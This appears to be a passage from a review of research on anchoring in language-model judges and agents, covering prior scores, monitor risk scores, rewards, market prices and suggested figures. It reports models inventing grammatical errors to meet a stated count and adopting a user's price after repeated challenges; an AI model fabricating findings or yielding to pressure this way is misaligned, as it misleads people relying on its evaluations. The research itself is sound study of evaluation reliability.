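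The warning worked better here than on the relativity summary. Among the 219 items, accuracy was 74.4% with and without the wrong label, and only 7 of 163 correct verdicts changed to that label, compared with 20 of 149 under step-by-step analysis. The warning helped less with the 222 errors, where seeing the old label still reduced corrections from 29.7% to 22.5%. Both instructions helped GPT-4.1 correct more errors even when no metadata was shown, so part of their benefit was unrelated to anchoring. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that developers must test any such instruction on the model and task they intend it for, and that leaving out irrelevant metadata is the more direct safeguard.

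### Why a second evaluation should be independent

Developers run a second evaluation because it may catch what the first one missed. It can do so only if the two evaluators make different mistakes. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, is the classic argument for this. If every member of a group is right more often than not, and they vote independently, the majority is right more often than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. Adding members does not help if they all make the same mistakes.

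Judge models already share many mistakes without seeing each other's verdicts. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to classify the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula turns this into a number of effective votes, meaning the number of independent judges who would provide as much information:

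effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

For the nine models this gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. The panel's majority was right 72% of the time. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. The best single judge was right 71.8% of the time, so the other eight added almost nothing to the panel's accuracy. The best judge beat the panel on two other datasets.

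Showing one judge's verdict to the next adds to this overlap. In the compliance data, GPT-4.1 made exactly the same mistake as the classifier in 146 of the 222 cases when it did not see the classifier's verdict, and in 181 when it did. The 35 extra agreements add no information about the messages, though they look like confirmation to anyone comparing the two labels.

If a second judge is influenced by the first judge's numerical grade, averaging the two grades counts the first judge's opinion twice. Suppose the first judge gives an answer 2.0 and the second would give it 4.0 on its own, for an average of 3.0. If the second judge sees the first grade and gives it a weight of a quarter, it reports 3.5 and the average falls to 2.75. The first judge's opinion then makes up 62.5% of the result, 50% directly and 12.5% through the second grade.

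This is a problem even if the second judge was right to take the first grade seriously. A single evaluator who wants the best estimate should use all available information, including a colleague's opinion, but someone combining several evaluations needs each evaluator to report only their own findings. Kapetanovic and colleagues base their hypothesis on this second aim, reasoning that if evaluations are independent, average grades should be the same in all three conditions. The experiment clearly shows that the averages differed for most of the models.

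### Why the shift may not be irrational

A score distorts a judgment only if the judge loses independence and also changes its judgment more than the information justifies. Three features of the experiment make this second condition hard to establish.

First, the judge could not tell that the prior score was random. A careful human grader who learned that three earlier attempts had failed, the last with 1.3 out of 5, might also look harder for faults in the fourth. Kapetanovic and colleagues accept this limit, describing their result as a finding about independence, and do not claim that models knowingly follow random values.

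Second, every prior score was below the pass mark, and most were far below what the answers deserved. Such scores would lower the grade whether the grader was pulled towards the number or became stricter with any work that had already failed. A prior score of 4.9 would have separated the two effects, because a pull would raise most grades while strictness would still lower them. Without high prior scores, the experiment also can't show whether an undeserved high score helps poor work pass, which would be the more dangerous error in a safety check.

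Third, no condition contained a plainly irrelevant number. The block with the prior score had a different layout from the revision notice and also gave an attempt number, so even comparing those two conditions doesn't isolate the effect of the score. Replacing the score in that block with, say, a ticket number would have shown how much of the change came from the score's meaning. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and filling it requires experiments with irrelevant numbers.

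The compliance data have a similar weakness despite their known answers, because the supplied label was always wrong. In the real system, the old classifier was right for 219 of the 441 items. GPT-4.1 without metadata was about as accurate, with 215 right (48 of the classifier's errors and 167 of its successes), so the old label was worth some attention. When GPT-4.1 was shown the classifier's real mistakes, it corrected 23 fewer of them. But without metadata it also got 52 items wrong that the classifier got right, and nobody tested how many of those it would fix if shown the correct label. If it fixed 23 or more, showing it the classifier's real labels would not have lowered its overall accuracy.

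### When the supplied score is correct

In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) had three models review 98 health research papers and score them from 1 to 4. Specialist reviewers had already agreed on a score for each paper. The prompt included a score attributed to a specialised screening model, with instructions to treat it as a Bayesian prior, meaning a starting estimate, and to depart from it only on substantial evidence in the paper.

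When the supplied score was the specialists' own, accuracy rose in all seven combinations of model and prompt in the main comparison. The share of exactly correct scores rose from 64% to 84% for the largest model, Llama-3.1-405B, and from 49% to 55% in the combination that gained least. A tendency to move towards the supplied verdict, whether it is right or wrong, could explain both this improvement and the harm in the compliance data. Neither study measured the net effect of scores that are right as often as a real evaluator's.

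Preiss and Yang also supplied each of the four possible scores for every paper. The final score matched the supplied one in 32% of cases, and the correlation between the two was 0.32. A reviewer that ignored the supplied score would have matched it 25% of the time, because one of the four would always equal its own score. This is a weak response for models that were instructed to start from the supplied score.

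The written reviews provide some support for the distortion view. When a supplied score brought a model's overly high score down to the specialists' level, the new review still missed most of the specialists' criticisms. Coverage of those criticisms was 0.24 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all), compared with 0.20 in reviews whose scores stayed too high. The reviews also praised novelty less when the score came down and emphasized strengths more when it went up. A person reading such a review would find arguments that fit the score and no sign that the score came first. However, another language model coded the reviews, and Preiss and Yang have not yet checked its coding against experts.

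### Verdicts on other work

A grade for one piece of work is not direct evidence about another, so a judgment that shifts in response to it is harder to defend as a use of evidence. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested this with 12 models and 63 items, asking whether a piece of code was ready for production, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. The models judged each item either alone or after 5 to 50 verdicts on other items in the same conversation. The earlier verdicts were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split.

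The history changed the model's usual verdict in 15% of cases. Fifty earlier verdicts had no more effect than five. Verdicts moved about twice as much on items where the model wavered when it saw them alone as on items where it always gave the same answer. An evenly split history shifted the probability of a "no" by about 10 percentage points, nearly as much as a history of mostly "no" (11 points). As with GPT-4.1 and the warning, the presence of earlier verdicts seems to have mattered more than their content.

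The direction of the shift is less clear. Temkit describes it as a move towards "no", but by the formula in the paper, the figures for the evenly split and mostly "no" histories mean that models said "no" less often. In a separate check of token probabilities in code review, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B also became more likely to say "yes", whether the history was mostly "yes" or mostly "no". Although the experiment is good evidence that earlier verdicts affect later ones, it only weakly supports the claim that later verdicts move towards the earlier ones.

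Code review was the most affected of Temkit's three subjects, although it was the least affected in the prior-score experiment. The questions differed, and "production-ready" is a vague standard. When five people sorted Temkit's code samples into good, bad and borderline, they agreed much less than they did about comments or meals. The prior-score result is not a good reason to assume that code review is safe from anchoring.

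*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) began with the observation that adding one example of a 4-point answer to the prompt of a judge that graded financial advice changed the scores of unrelated answers. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes using this sensitivity on purpose, by placing one scored answer from the same category in the context so that the judge applies the scale more consistently. A shift in scores may then be intended, because the example can show the judge how strict to be. Earlier verdicts in Temkit's conversations could have worked as hints about strictness too, but that would not explain why an evenly split history had so large an effect.

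### Other reviewers' opinions

Judges may also see what other models said about the question. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had six judge models rate the same answers from 1 to 5, once without other views and once with the views of six fictitious named people. These people either all gave the correct answer, all gave the same wrong one or split evenly.

The judges reacted in opposite directions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when the visible views were correct and lower ones when they were wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse, and Qwen2.5-7B hardly changed. Seeing six correct answers may make the faults of a seventh more obvious, which would be a contrast effect, the opposite of anchoring. Adding a fixed amount to every rating would not correct for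 such reactions. Guerra and colleagues suggest that judges rate an answer blind, then report whether the discussion changes their rating.

Some additional context helped. When the four open-weight judges had the official correct answer, their average score for known correct answers rose from 3.9 to 4.9, and their average for known wrong ones fell from 2.3 to 1.6. The judges needed information they could check the answer against, and strangers' opinions did not serve that purpose well.

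False opinions can distort a judgment more when they appear to be the majority's. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment that added statements that most people preferred the wrong answer. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions of human preference, even for DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. In that reasoning, the model often began with its own assessment, noted that the majority disagreed, and then changed its criteria to support the majority's choice. Reasoning models resisted better on factual questions. Debate between judges doesn't reliably help either. In *Judging with Many Minds* (2025), biases grew sharply after the first exchange between two models and stayed high in later rounds.

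### When seeing an earlier label helps

The best counterexample comes from education research. In *AI Annotation Orchestration*, Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had three models label 1,881 tutors' messages from online mathematics lessons, using categories such as giving a hint or correcting an error. They then showed a model the earlier label and asked it to check the definitions and keep or revise the label.

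Agreement with the reference labels was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Average kappa rose substantially, from 0.32 after the first pass to 0.64 when the same model checked its own labels and 0.44 when a different model checked them. In some pairings of different models, the second pass lowered agreement. The average increase still contradicts any claim that a judge who sees an earlier verdict is bound to repeat it.

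Two differences from the compliance test may explain the contrast. These labels were genuine attempts, and many were correct, whereas the compliance test gave GPT-4.1 only wrong ones. The prompt here also required the model to check the earlier label against the definitions, while the compliance prompt only included the label in the metadata.

The improvement does not show that seeing the label helped. Ahtisham and colleagues compared a second pass with no second pass, and a model might have gained just as much from applying the definitions again without seeing its first label. One of the three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also helped produce the reference labels, so they are not fully independent of the models. The researchers would have needed a blind second pass, equivalent to the condition without metadata in the prior-score experiment, to learn whether the earlier label helped or hurt.

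## The view that the model uses the score as evidence

On the view that models use scores as evidence, it is reasonable for a judge to adjust its verdict somewhat after seeing an earlier one. The adjustment is an error only if it is larger or smaller than the earlier score justifies. A blind second pass, in which the judge doesn't see the earlier verdict, would show whether seeing it helps, but not how large the adjustment should be.

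If models use the score as evidence, they should follow it more closely when it comes from a more reliable source, and less closely when they have better information of their own. Neither pattern has to hold if the score simply distorts the model's judgment or if the model copies it.

### How much weight a score deserves

Suppose an agent estimates the risk of an action at 30 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a monitor (a separate program that checks the agent's actions) gives it a 70. Assume that both figures are right on average but miss the true value by random amounts, and that the two errors are unrelated. The agent has to choose a weight w for the score:

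final answer = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × score

The variance of an estimate is its average squared error, and the square root of the variance, the standard deviation, is roughly the size of a typical error. Since the two errors are unrelated, the variance of the final answer is

(1 − w)² × own variance + w² × score variance

A small w keeps most of the agent's own error, and a large w brings in most of the monitor's. The best compromise is where the derivative with respect to w is zero:

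−2(1 − w) × own variance + 2w × score variance = 0

Solving for w gives the warranted weight, the share of influence that the score deserves:

w = own variance ÷ (own variance + score variance)

Research on how people combine sight and touch uses this rule as a benchmark. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) apply the rule to models that combine text and images.

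Suppose the agent's own estimate is 30, with a standard deviation of 10, and the monitor's score is 70, with a standard deviation of 20. The variances are 100 and 400, so the monitor's score should get a weight of 100 ÷ 500 = 0.2, and the agent should answer 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 70 = 38. An agent that answers 58 has moved 28 of the 40 points towards the monitor's score, so it has given that score a weight of 0.7.

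| Weight on the score | Answer | Typical error (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | 38 | 8.9 |
| 0.4 | 46 | 10.0 |
| 0.7 | 58 | 14.3 |
| 1 | 70 | 20.0 |

Seeing the score makes the agent more accurate if it gives the score a weight below 0.4, which is twice the warranted weight, and less accurate if the weight is higher. An agent that answers 58 is right to move upwards, but it would be more accurate if it had never seen the score.

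The weight w is also the slope, because each extra point of score moves the answer by w points. In this example, the ideal anchoring index would be 0.2, so an index of 0 would be a mistake. We therefore can't tell whether an index shows bias until we have worked out what it should have been.

The calculation changes if the errors are related. An agent and a monitor that read the same transcript may both fall for the same misleading passage. If their errors have a correlation of r, the warranted weight becomes

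w = (own variance − r × own SD × score SD) ÷ (own variance + score variance − 2r × own SD × score SD)

where SD is the standard deviation. With r = 0.5, the top line is 100 − 0.5 × 10 × 20 = 0. The warranted weight falls to zero, and the agent should stay at 30. The monitor's score then repeats part of the agent's own error and adds more noise, so it has nothing to contribute to the average. If the correlation were higher still, the best weight would be negative, and the agent should move slightly away from the score.

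Such correlations are realistic. Kohli's nine judge models had an average error correlation of 0.39, which in this example would give a warranted weight of 0.06 and an answer of about 33. The 0.39 came from a classification task, so it is only a rough guide to errors on a risk scale. A line such as "Risk: 70" includes neither a standard deviation nor a correlation, so the model has to estimate how much weight to give it.

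### Known facts and invented quantities

Under the formula, a model that is certain of the answer has zero variance of its own and should ignore any score, while a model with no idea of the answer should adopt almost any score that carries some information.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found anchoring close to both extremes in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The median anchoring index was exactly 0 for general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 for questions about invented quantities that the model could not have met in training. Bose gives about 0.49 as the human figure. The result was much the same when the prompt told the model that it was taking part in a study of anchoring bias.

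Bose called the effect mechanical in earlier drafts, but the later version gives equal weight to another explanation. When a question is about an invented quantity, the anchor is the only information in the prompt, so a model that adopts it may be acting rationally. On this reading, the main difference between the model and people is that someone who knows a little about a subject relies partly on that knowledge and partly on the anchor, while the model does not combine the two.

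The experiment doesn't establish that this reading is correct, because a model that copied the nearest number whenever it could not recall an answer would produce the same two indices. The rational explanation also requires the anchor to carry some information. If the model had reason to think the number was random, it should give it no weight, however little it knew. In 3 to 4% of answers on invented quantities, the model rejected a very small anchor and gave a figure many orders of magnitude larger, which hints at a plausibility check. But Bose tested anchoring on only one model and has not yet run questions of graded difficulty, which would show whether the index rises gradually as knowledge falls.

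### When the model has some information of its own

In experiments with images, researchers can give a model partial knowledge by blurring a picture by a chosen amount. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a test in which six models estimated the position of a marker on a ruled line. An image showed the marker as a spot with varying blur, and a sentence gave its position as an interval of varying width. On the key trials, the image and the sentence disagreed slightly, so a model's answer showed how much weight it gave each. The researchers also measured each model's errors with the image alone and with the sentence alone, and used them to calculate the ideal weights.

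All six models gave the image more weight when it deserved more, so the first prediction of the evidence view holds, but the adjustments were too small. When the ideal weight on the image rose by 10 percentage points, the actual weight rose by about 8 points in the best model, Qwen3-VL-32B, and by about 1 point in the worst, Phi-4-multimodal. The two models that read the ruler least accurately also over-relied on the sentence the most.

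Between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the stated interval. An average weight of 0.7 on the text can mean that every answer moves 70% of the way towards it, or that 70% of answers copy it and the rest ignore it. The average is the same in both cases, but only the first follows the formula.

Ma and colleagues found a similar mixture in nine models. Many relied less on an image after the researchers blurred it. GPT-5 Mini read a text description of a maze almost perfectly, but it still gave too much weight to the image, which it read much less accurately. Llama-4 Maverick made smaller errors than the formula's weighted average would have produced, so a weighted average is not always the best a model can do.

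In another condition, the prompt gave a range that earlier observations supposedly fell in, such as 0.1 to 0.3. Errors increased when the researchers deliberately made this range misleading. The formula assumes that a score is right on average, so a model that treats a biased score as unbiased will err in a consistent direction, even if it has judged the random error correctly.

### An adviser's stated accuracy

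Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, gave models advice with a number for its reliability. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. The researchers then told it that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had chosen the same option or the other. They measured Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two answers.

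Bayes' rule gives the ideal response. Suppose Gemma is 80% confident in option B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time prefers A. The probability that B is correct becomes

(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.63

Gemma should be less confident but keep its answer. In general, a model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma switched more than half the time if its confidence was below a certain level. The table compares that level with the one the rule implies.

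| Adviser's stated accuracy | Switch if own confidence is below | Gemma switched if below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma switched answers more often when the adviser's stated accuracy was higher, as it should. But it switched far too easily, and often did so even when the adviser had 50% accuracy on a question with two options and the prompt included the fact that this is no better than a coin toss.

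On average, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule warrants, while supporting advice changed it 1.1 times as much. In the example above, a fall 2.58 times the warranted size would take its confidence in B from 0.80 to about 0.37, and it would switch to A. Giving all advice the same excessive weight can't explain this difference, because that would exaggerate both kinds of change. The prompt also described the adviser as trained on the same data as Gemma, which suggests that they share errors and would justify trusting the advice less than the calculation assumes.

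Opposing advice changed Gemma's answer in 39% of cases when its first answer was visible, compared with 85% when it was hidden. GPT-4o also gave too much weight to opposing advice, whereas a small DeepSeek model hardly followed the adviser. The experimenters invented the adviser and chose its answers, so the study can't show whether such advice would make a model more accurate.

### Confidence levels exchanged between agents

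Agents that work on the same question often share confidence levels along with their answers. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) includes a prompt that shows each agent the debate so far with confidence scores from 0 to 100, and tells it to pay special attention to the scores because they reflect how reliable each argument is. The comparison prompt omits both the scores and this instruction, so comparing the two prompts cannot separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the instruction.

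Such a score is useful evidence only if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that 78.5 to 95.6% of confidence scores, depending on the model, were the maximum of 100. On a set of hard arithmetic problems, debating agents built on the model Ministral had an average confidence of 98.1 but were right only 14.4% of the time. For the model Qwen, agents with correct answers were on average only 1.6 points more confident than those with wrong ones. Confidence was also a poorer guide to correctness when agents debated than when they corrected their own work alone.

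Agents' confidence seems to persist more than it responds to new information. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), agents' confidence after the second round of debate correlated at 0.69 with their confidence after the first, but at only 0.10 with whether they were right. Answers with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right about 58% of the time, slightly less often than answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7. Showing agents the full history of the previous round raised accuracy on one dataset from 78.8% to 83.6%, but that history contained much more than confidence scores, so the gain is weak evidence about the effect of the scores themselves.

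*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) separates two problems: an agent may report a confidence that doesn't match its accuracy, and other agents may misuse even a well-calibrated score. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train models to avoid both. No published experiment seems to keep a debater's argument the same and change only the confidence attached to it, so it is unclear how much agents respond to each other's numbers. Because those numbers are of poor quality, there is little reason to hope that they improve results by themselves.

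### Rewards for earlier attempts

A reward can be far more reliable than an agent's confidence. In Kwon and colleagues' coding tasks, the reward was the share of automatic tests that an earlier program had passed, which is almost exactly what the model was trying to improve. A model that used rewards as evidence should have given these rewards a lot of weight.

Kwon and colleagues let models build up their own record of attempts, and also ran a version in which every condition showed the same five attempts and only the rewards differed. They classed a task as reward-sensitive if the model wrote better programs with true rewards than in any of three other conditions: flipped rewards, random rewards, and no earlier attempts. Only 14 of 360 combinations of task and model met this standard. In another 133, the model improved whether or not the rewards were true, and in the remaining 213 it did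 not improve.

Showing Qwen-3.5-9B an earlier program made it more likely to write the same program again. A high reward strengthened this tendency and a low one weakened it, but the largest effect of a reward was only about 14% of the effect of showing the program at all. Adding true rewards raised the share of exact repeats of the best program from 1.8% to 3.0%, whereas moving that program to the end of the list raised it to 13.2%. These models seem to have given accurate rewards too little weight, the reverse of the problem in the prior-score experiment. All six models were small or mid-sized, so larger ones may use rewards better.

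Song and colleagues argue that a model can learn from rewards in its context. GPT-4.1 played the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, and its own ratings of how promising each step was served as the rewards. It solved 90% of the problems over 50 attempts with earlier answers and ratings in context, compared with 49% when the researchers picked the best of many independent attempts. The independent attempts had neither earlier answers nor ratings to learn from, so this comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two. A version without rewards also did worse, but its instructions differed too, asking only for an answer unlike the previous ones. Flipping the rewards, as Kwon and colleagues did, is a cleaner test of whether the reward values matter.

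Another of Song's experiments is harder to explain as imitation. A model tried to write the abstracts of research papers that had appeared after its training, with a numeric reward as its only feedback. Its abstracts kept getting closer to the real ones over 200 attempts, while independent attempts soon stopped improving. The model could learn about the real abstracts only through the rewards, so it must have made some use of them. Perhaps rewards matter most when a model has no good idea of what to write, which would fit the warranted-weight formula, but neither study tested this directly.

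Models also react to features of a reward that carry no information. In *Semantic Bandits* (2026), models repeatedly chose between options with unknown payoffs, and they tried other options much more often when rewards were negative than when equivalent rewards were positive. Payoffs of −2 and −1, for example, rank two options the same way as payoffs of 8 and 9, so a model that used rewards only as evidence would treat the two pairs alike. The result suggests that models bring expectations about what a normal reward looks like, though the task was simple and the researchers call for more experiments before drawing firm statistical conclusions.

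The prompts in these studies presented each reward as a plain fact. No study appears to have tested whether a model would discount a reward described as noisy or unreliable.

### Market prices and crowd forecasts

Forecasting is a better test of whether numbers improve results, because forecasts can be checked against what happened. In a prediction market, people bet on future events, and the price serves as a probability. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) gave agents the price "as an anchor" and let them search the web before answering. Murphy reports that the price substantially improved the forecasts on market questions.

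The agents still found it hard to beat the market price. Murphy scored forecasts on an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% gives 50. On the 200 market questions, repeating the market price would have scored 81.5, while ordinary search agents that saw the price scored between 78.9 and 80.4, depending on the model. Murphy's own system, which also keeps a running summary of the evidence with a current probability, scored 83.8, but its lead over the price could be due to chance. A price can clearly be useful to an agent even when the agent's forecasts improve little on it.

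Keeping the running summary raised the score by about 5 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4 points for Gemini 3 Flash, but did not help GPT-5.4. All of these agents had the price, so how an agent organises its other evidence seems to affect how much it can improve on a good external number.

Outcomes can also be used to estimate how much weight a score deserves. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes how market prices and model forecasts were combined to find the mixture that best matched what happened. On a set of questions from busier markets, the best mixture gave about a third of the weight to the model and two-thirds to the price, and it outperformed either alone. On ForecastBench, a widely used set of forecasting questions, adding the price did not improve the system's forecasts. That could be because the forecasts were better than the price, or because they already reflected the information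 in it. Either way, a fixed instruction to trust the market would have suited only the first set of questions.

A developer can apply such a weight in ordinary code instead of asking the model to do it. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) reports on markets where people bet on whether a company will mention a given word in a call with investors. Forecasts were better calibrated when the prompt presented the price as a baseline for the model to evaluate. Combining that forecast with the price afterwards improved predictions further, so the model had not made the best use of the price on its own.

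The wording of a prompt can make it hard to tell whether a model is using a number as evidence or following an instruction. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), GPT-4 and Claude 2 made a forecast, then saw the median forecast of a human crowd and could revise their own. The prompt included a statement that a single forecaster can rarely do better than a crowd, and an instruction to balance the risks of trusting the crowd too little and too much. A model that moved towards the median might have been weighing the number or following this advice. A cleaner design would attribute the same probability to a large, active market in some prompts and to a handful of amateurs in others, then compare the revisions. None of these forecasting studies appears to have done this, so it is unclear whether models consider a forecast's reliability as well as its value.

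### Risk scores

No published experiment appears to have given an agent a risk score for its own planned action, varied both the score and its stated accuracy, and checked whether the agent's decisions improved. Systems that return a guardrail's verdict to an agent don't fill this gap if they also order the agent to stop, as the template described earlier does.

The closest test used a different kind of risk number, a client's willingness to take financial risks. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) asked seven recent models what share of a client's savings should go into stocks. They used the profiles of 800 real American households in which the same person answered a four-level question about risk in 2007 and again in 2009. The two prompts for each household differed only in that answer. When the answer changed, the recommended share of stocks shifted by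 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

These answers are noisy, since 41% of people in the survey gave a different answer two years later. The correlation between the two answers was 0.47, so by a standard method about 47% of the variation between people reflects lasting attitudes and 53% is noise. Age, wealth and other facts in the profile already predict 21 of those 47 percentage points, so the answer can add information about only the other 26. The warranted weight is then 26 ÷ (26 + 53), or about 0.33.

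Bakshi and colleagues compared the models' responses with and without a note that described such answers as very reliable. If the models had discounted the answer properly without the note, their slope would have been about a third of the slope with it. Instead, it was 96 to 100% of that slope for five models, 89% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, so by default they treated a noisy number almost as if it were exact.

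A note describing the answers as not very reliable did reduce the slope, to between 37 and 46% of its usual value in four models, which is near the warranted amount, but only to 91% in GPT-6.1 Sol. However, the note also raised the recommended stock holding from 4% to 22% for clients who had refused to take any financial risk. The models moved everyone towards a generic middle allocation, whereas the formula would have moved each client towards the attitude to risk that their own circumstances predicted. The advice can therefore be wrong even when a model reduces the weight on the answers by the right amount.

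The size of the overreaction depends on some assumptions. The two surveys were taken before and after the 2008 financial crisis, so some people may really have changed their minds. If the true reliability were 0.8 instead of 0.47, Claude Sonnet 5.5's response would be about right, although the other six models would still overreact. Unlike a monitor's risk score, a client's answer is also partly a preference that an adviser ought to respect.

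Asking the client about a changed answer worked better than warning the models about unreliability. In a scripted test, a one-level change in the answer moved the recommendation by 33.5 points on average. A note about unreliability reduced this to 17.8 points, but it also halved the response to genuine changes. When the adviser instead asked about the change, the recommendation moved by only 1.9 points if the client said it was a mistake, and the models followed the change fully if the client confirmed it. This was a best case, because the replies were unambiguous and the researchers supplied the question. An agent that receives only a risk score from a monitor usually has no such reply to consult.

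## The view that the model copies or obeys the number

A model can give an answer that matches a score without changing its own estimate, much as an employee may put a manager's figure in a report without believing it. The distortion view and the evidence view both assume that the score changes the answer by first changing the estimate.

### Copying, obeying and re-estimating

Suppose an agent reviewing a program would report three bugs on its own, but reports six when its context contains the line "Expected issues: 6". The agent may have re-estimated, searching again because of the line and concluding that there are six bugs. It may have copied the nearest number that looked like an answer, or obeyed the line by treating six as a quota to fill. If the line came from a user, the agent may have reported six to please that user. The anchoring index would be the same in every case.

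Small models can copy a number almost mechanically. Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, took school mathematics problems that three models had solved correctly and inserted a wrong number into their working, just before the final answer. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, then gave the wrong number as their answer 87 to 95% of the time. They copied it in almost 90% of cases when it followed "the answer is", but in only 21% (Qwen) and 34% (Llama) when it followed "Note:".

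Copying also hid Qwen's ability to calculate. When Liu replaced the correct result at the end of Qwen's working with a wrong one, Qwen's accuracy fell to 8%. When the working stopped before the result, leaving no number to copy, Qwen got 40% right. The third model, Gemma-2-2B, copied the wrong number in fewer than 20% of cases, and models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were also more selective. The experiment therefore shows that some models simply copy a number, but not that this is common in the much larger models that now run agents.

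### ErrorBench

In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) tested larger models on a task where the number could act as a quota. The test, ErrorBench, uses 123 four-sentence passages from essays by learners of English, each with three to seven grammatical errors marked by an annotator. Six models had to list the errors, one per line, and then give the total.

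Yang used five prompts. The first asked whether the passage had any errors, and the second stated that it did. The other three stated that it had "exactly" the correct number of errors, two more or two fewer. Each model answered each prompt once for every passage, giving 3,690 responses. The table shows how far the models' totals were from the annotator's on average.

| Model | No number stated | Number two too low | Number two too high | Difference between low and high |
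|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | −1.7 | +2.0 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.3 | −1.3 | +2.0 | 3.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | −1.6 | +2.0 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | −1.7 | +1.9 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.1 | −2.6 | −2.4 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.8 | −3.0 | −2.9 | 0.1 |

With low and high numbers four apart, the anchoring index was between 0.82 and 0.94 for the GPT and Claude models and about 0.05 for the Gemini models. The GPT and Claude models repeated the high number exactly in 93 to 100% of passages, and the Gemini models never did. GPT-5.4 normally reported about seven errors too many. When the prompt stated a number two too high, it reported that number every time, which lowered its count by about five.

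The Gemini models may not be better at resisting such numbers. They reported two to three fewer errors than there were under every prompt, and Yang notes that this underreporting could hide any response to the number.

A high index is not necessarily a mistake here either. Someone who states an exact number of errors presumably knows it, so the warranted weight could be close to 1. The important question is whether the number helped the models find the errors.

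### Better totals, but hardly better corrections

Yang's count score compares only the totals. If a passage has four errors, a model that reports six errors gets 0.8, and a model that reports four gets 1, even if none of the four is real. In a second run on 83 passages, Yang also asked for a corrected text and compared the changes with those of two annotators. Stating the true number raised the count score by 0.22 on average but the correction score by only 0.04. The two scores use different scales, so the exact ratio means little, but the count score improved reliably more than the correction score in every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro.

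Even a small improvement need not come from knowing the true number. Yang also scored the errors that models described in the main experiment, giving credit for any overlap with the annotator's. All six models scored best on this measure when the stated number was two below the true one. This is probably because the measure penalises false errors more than missed ones, which favours a model that lists only the errors it is surest of. If so, the stated number changed how many errors the models reported but had little effect on how many they could find.

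Individual responses fit this view. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only "theirselves" when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt stated that there were six errors, it listed "theirselves" again and invented five more: four non-existent spaces before punctuation marks and an unnecessary article before "depression". It missed the other three real errors both times. In another passage with four errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 listed 11 errors when the prompt gave no number but only two when the prompt stated two. The shorter list left out the misspelling "intesively", which the longer one had included.

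### A price suggested by a colleague

Numbers in a conversation often come from someone with a view about the answer. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to price a new T-shirt, and collected more than 350,000 recommendations. The brief gave a production cost of $12 and a price range of $40 to $95 for similar premium shirts. Without a suggested price, Claude recommended about $64 on average and GPT about $57.

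In one version, the prompt mentioned a price suggested by an intern, a manager, the consulting firm McKinsey or another source, and the model then answered. In the other, the model answered first, and the user then asked, "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and mentioned the suggested price. If the model did not adopt it, the user repeated the challenge up to four times. The table shows how often Claude recommended exactly the suggested price.

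| Suggested price | Suggestion before first answer | After one challenge | After up to five challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| $30 | 2.9% | 83.5% | 99.5% |
| $52 | 23.2% | 99.6% | 100% |
| $78 | 14.8% | 97.5% | 100% |
| $100 | 0.1% | 63.6% | 99.3% |
| $160 | 0% | 12.6% | 83.4% |
| $1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

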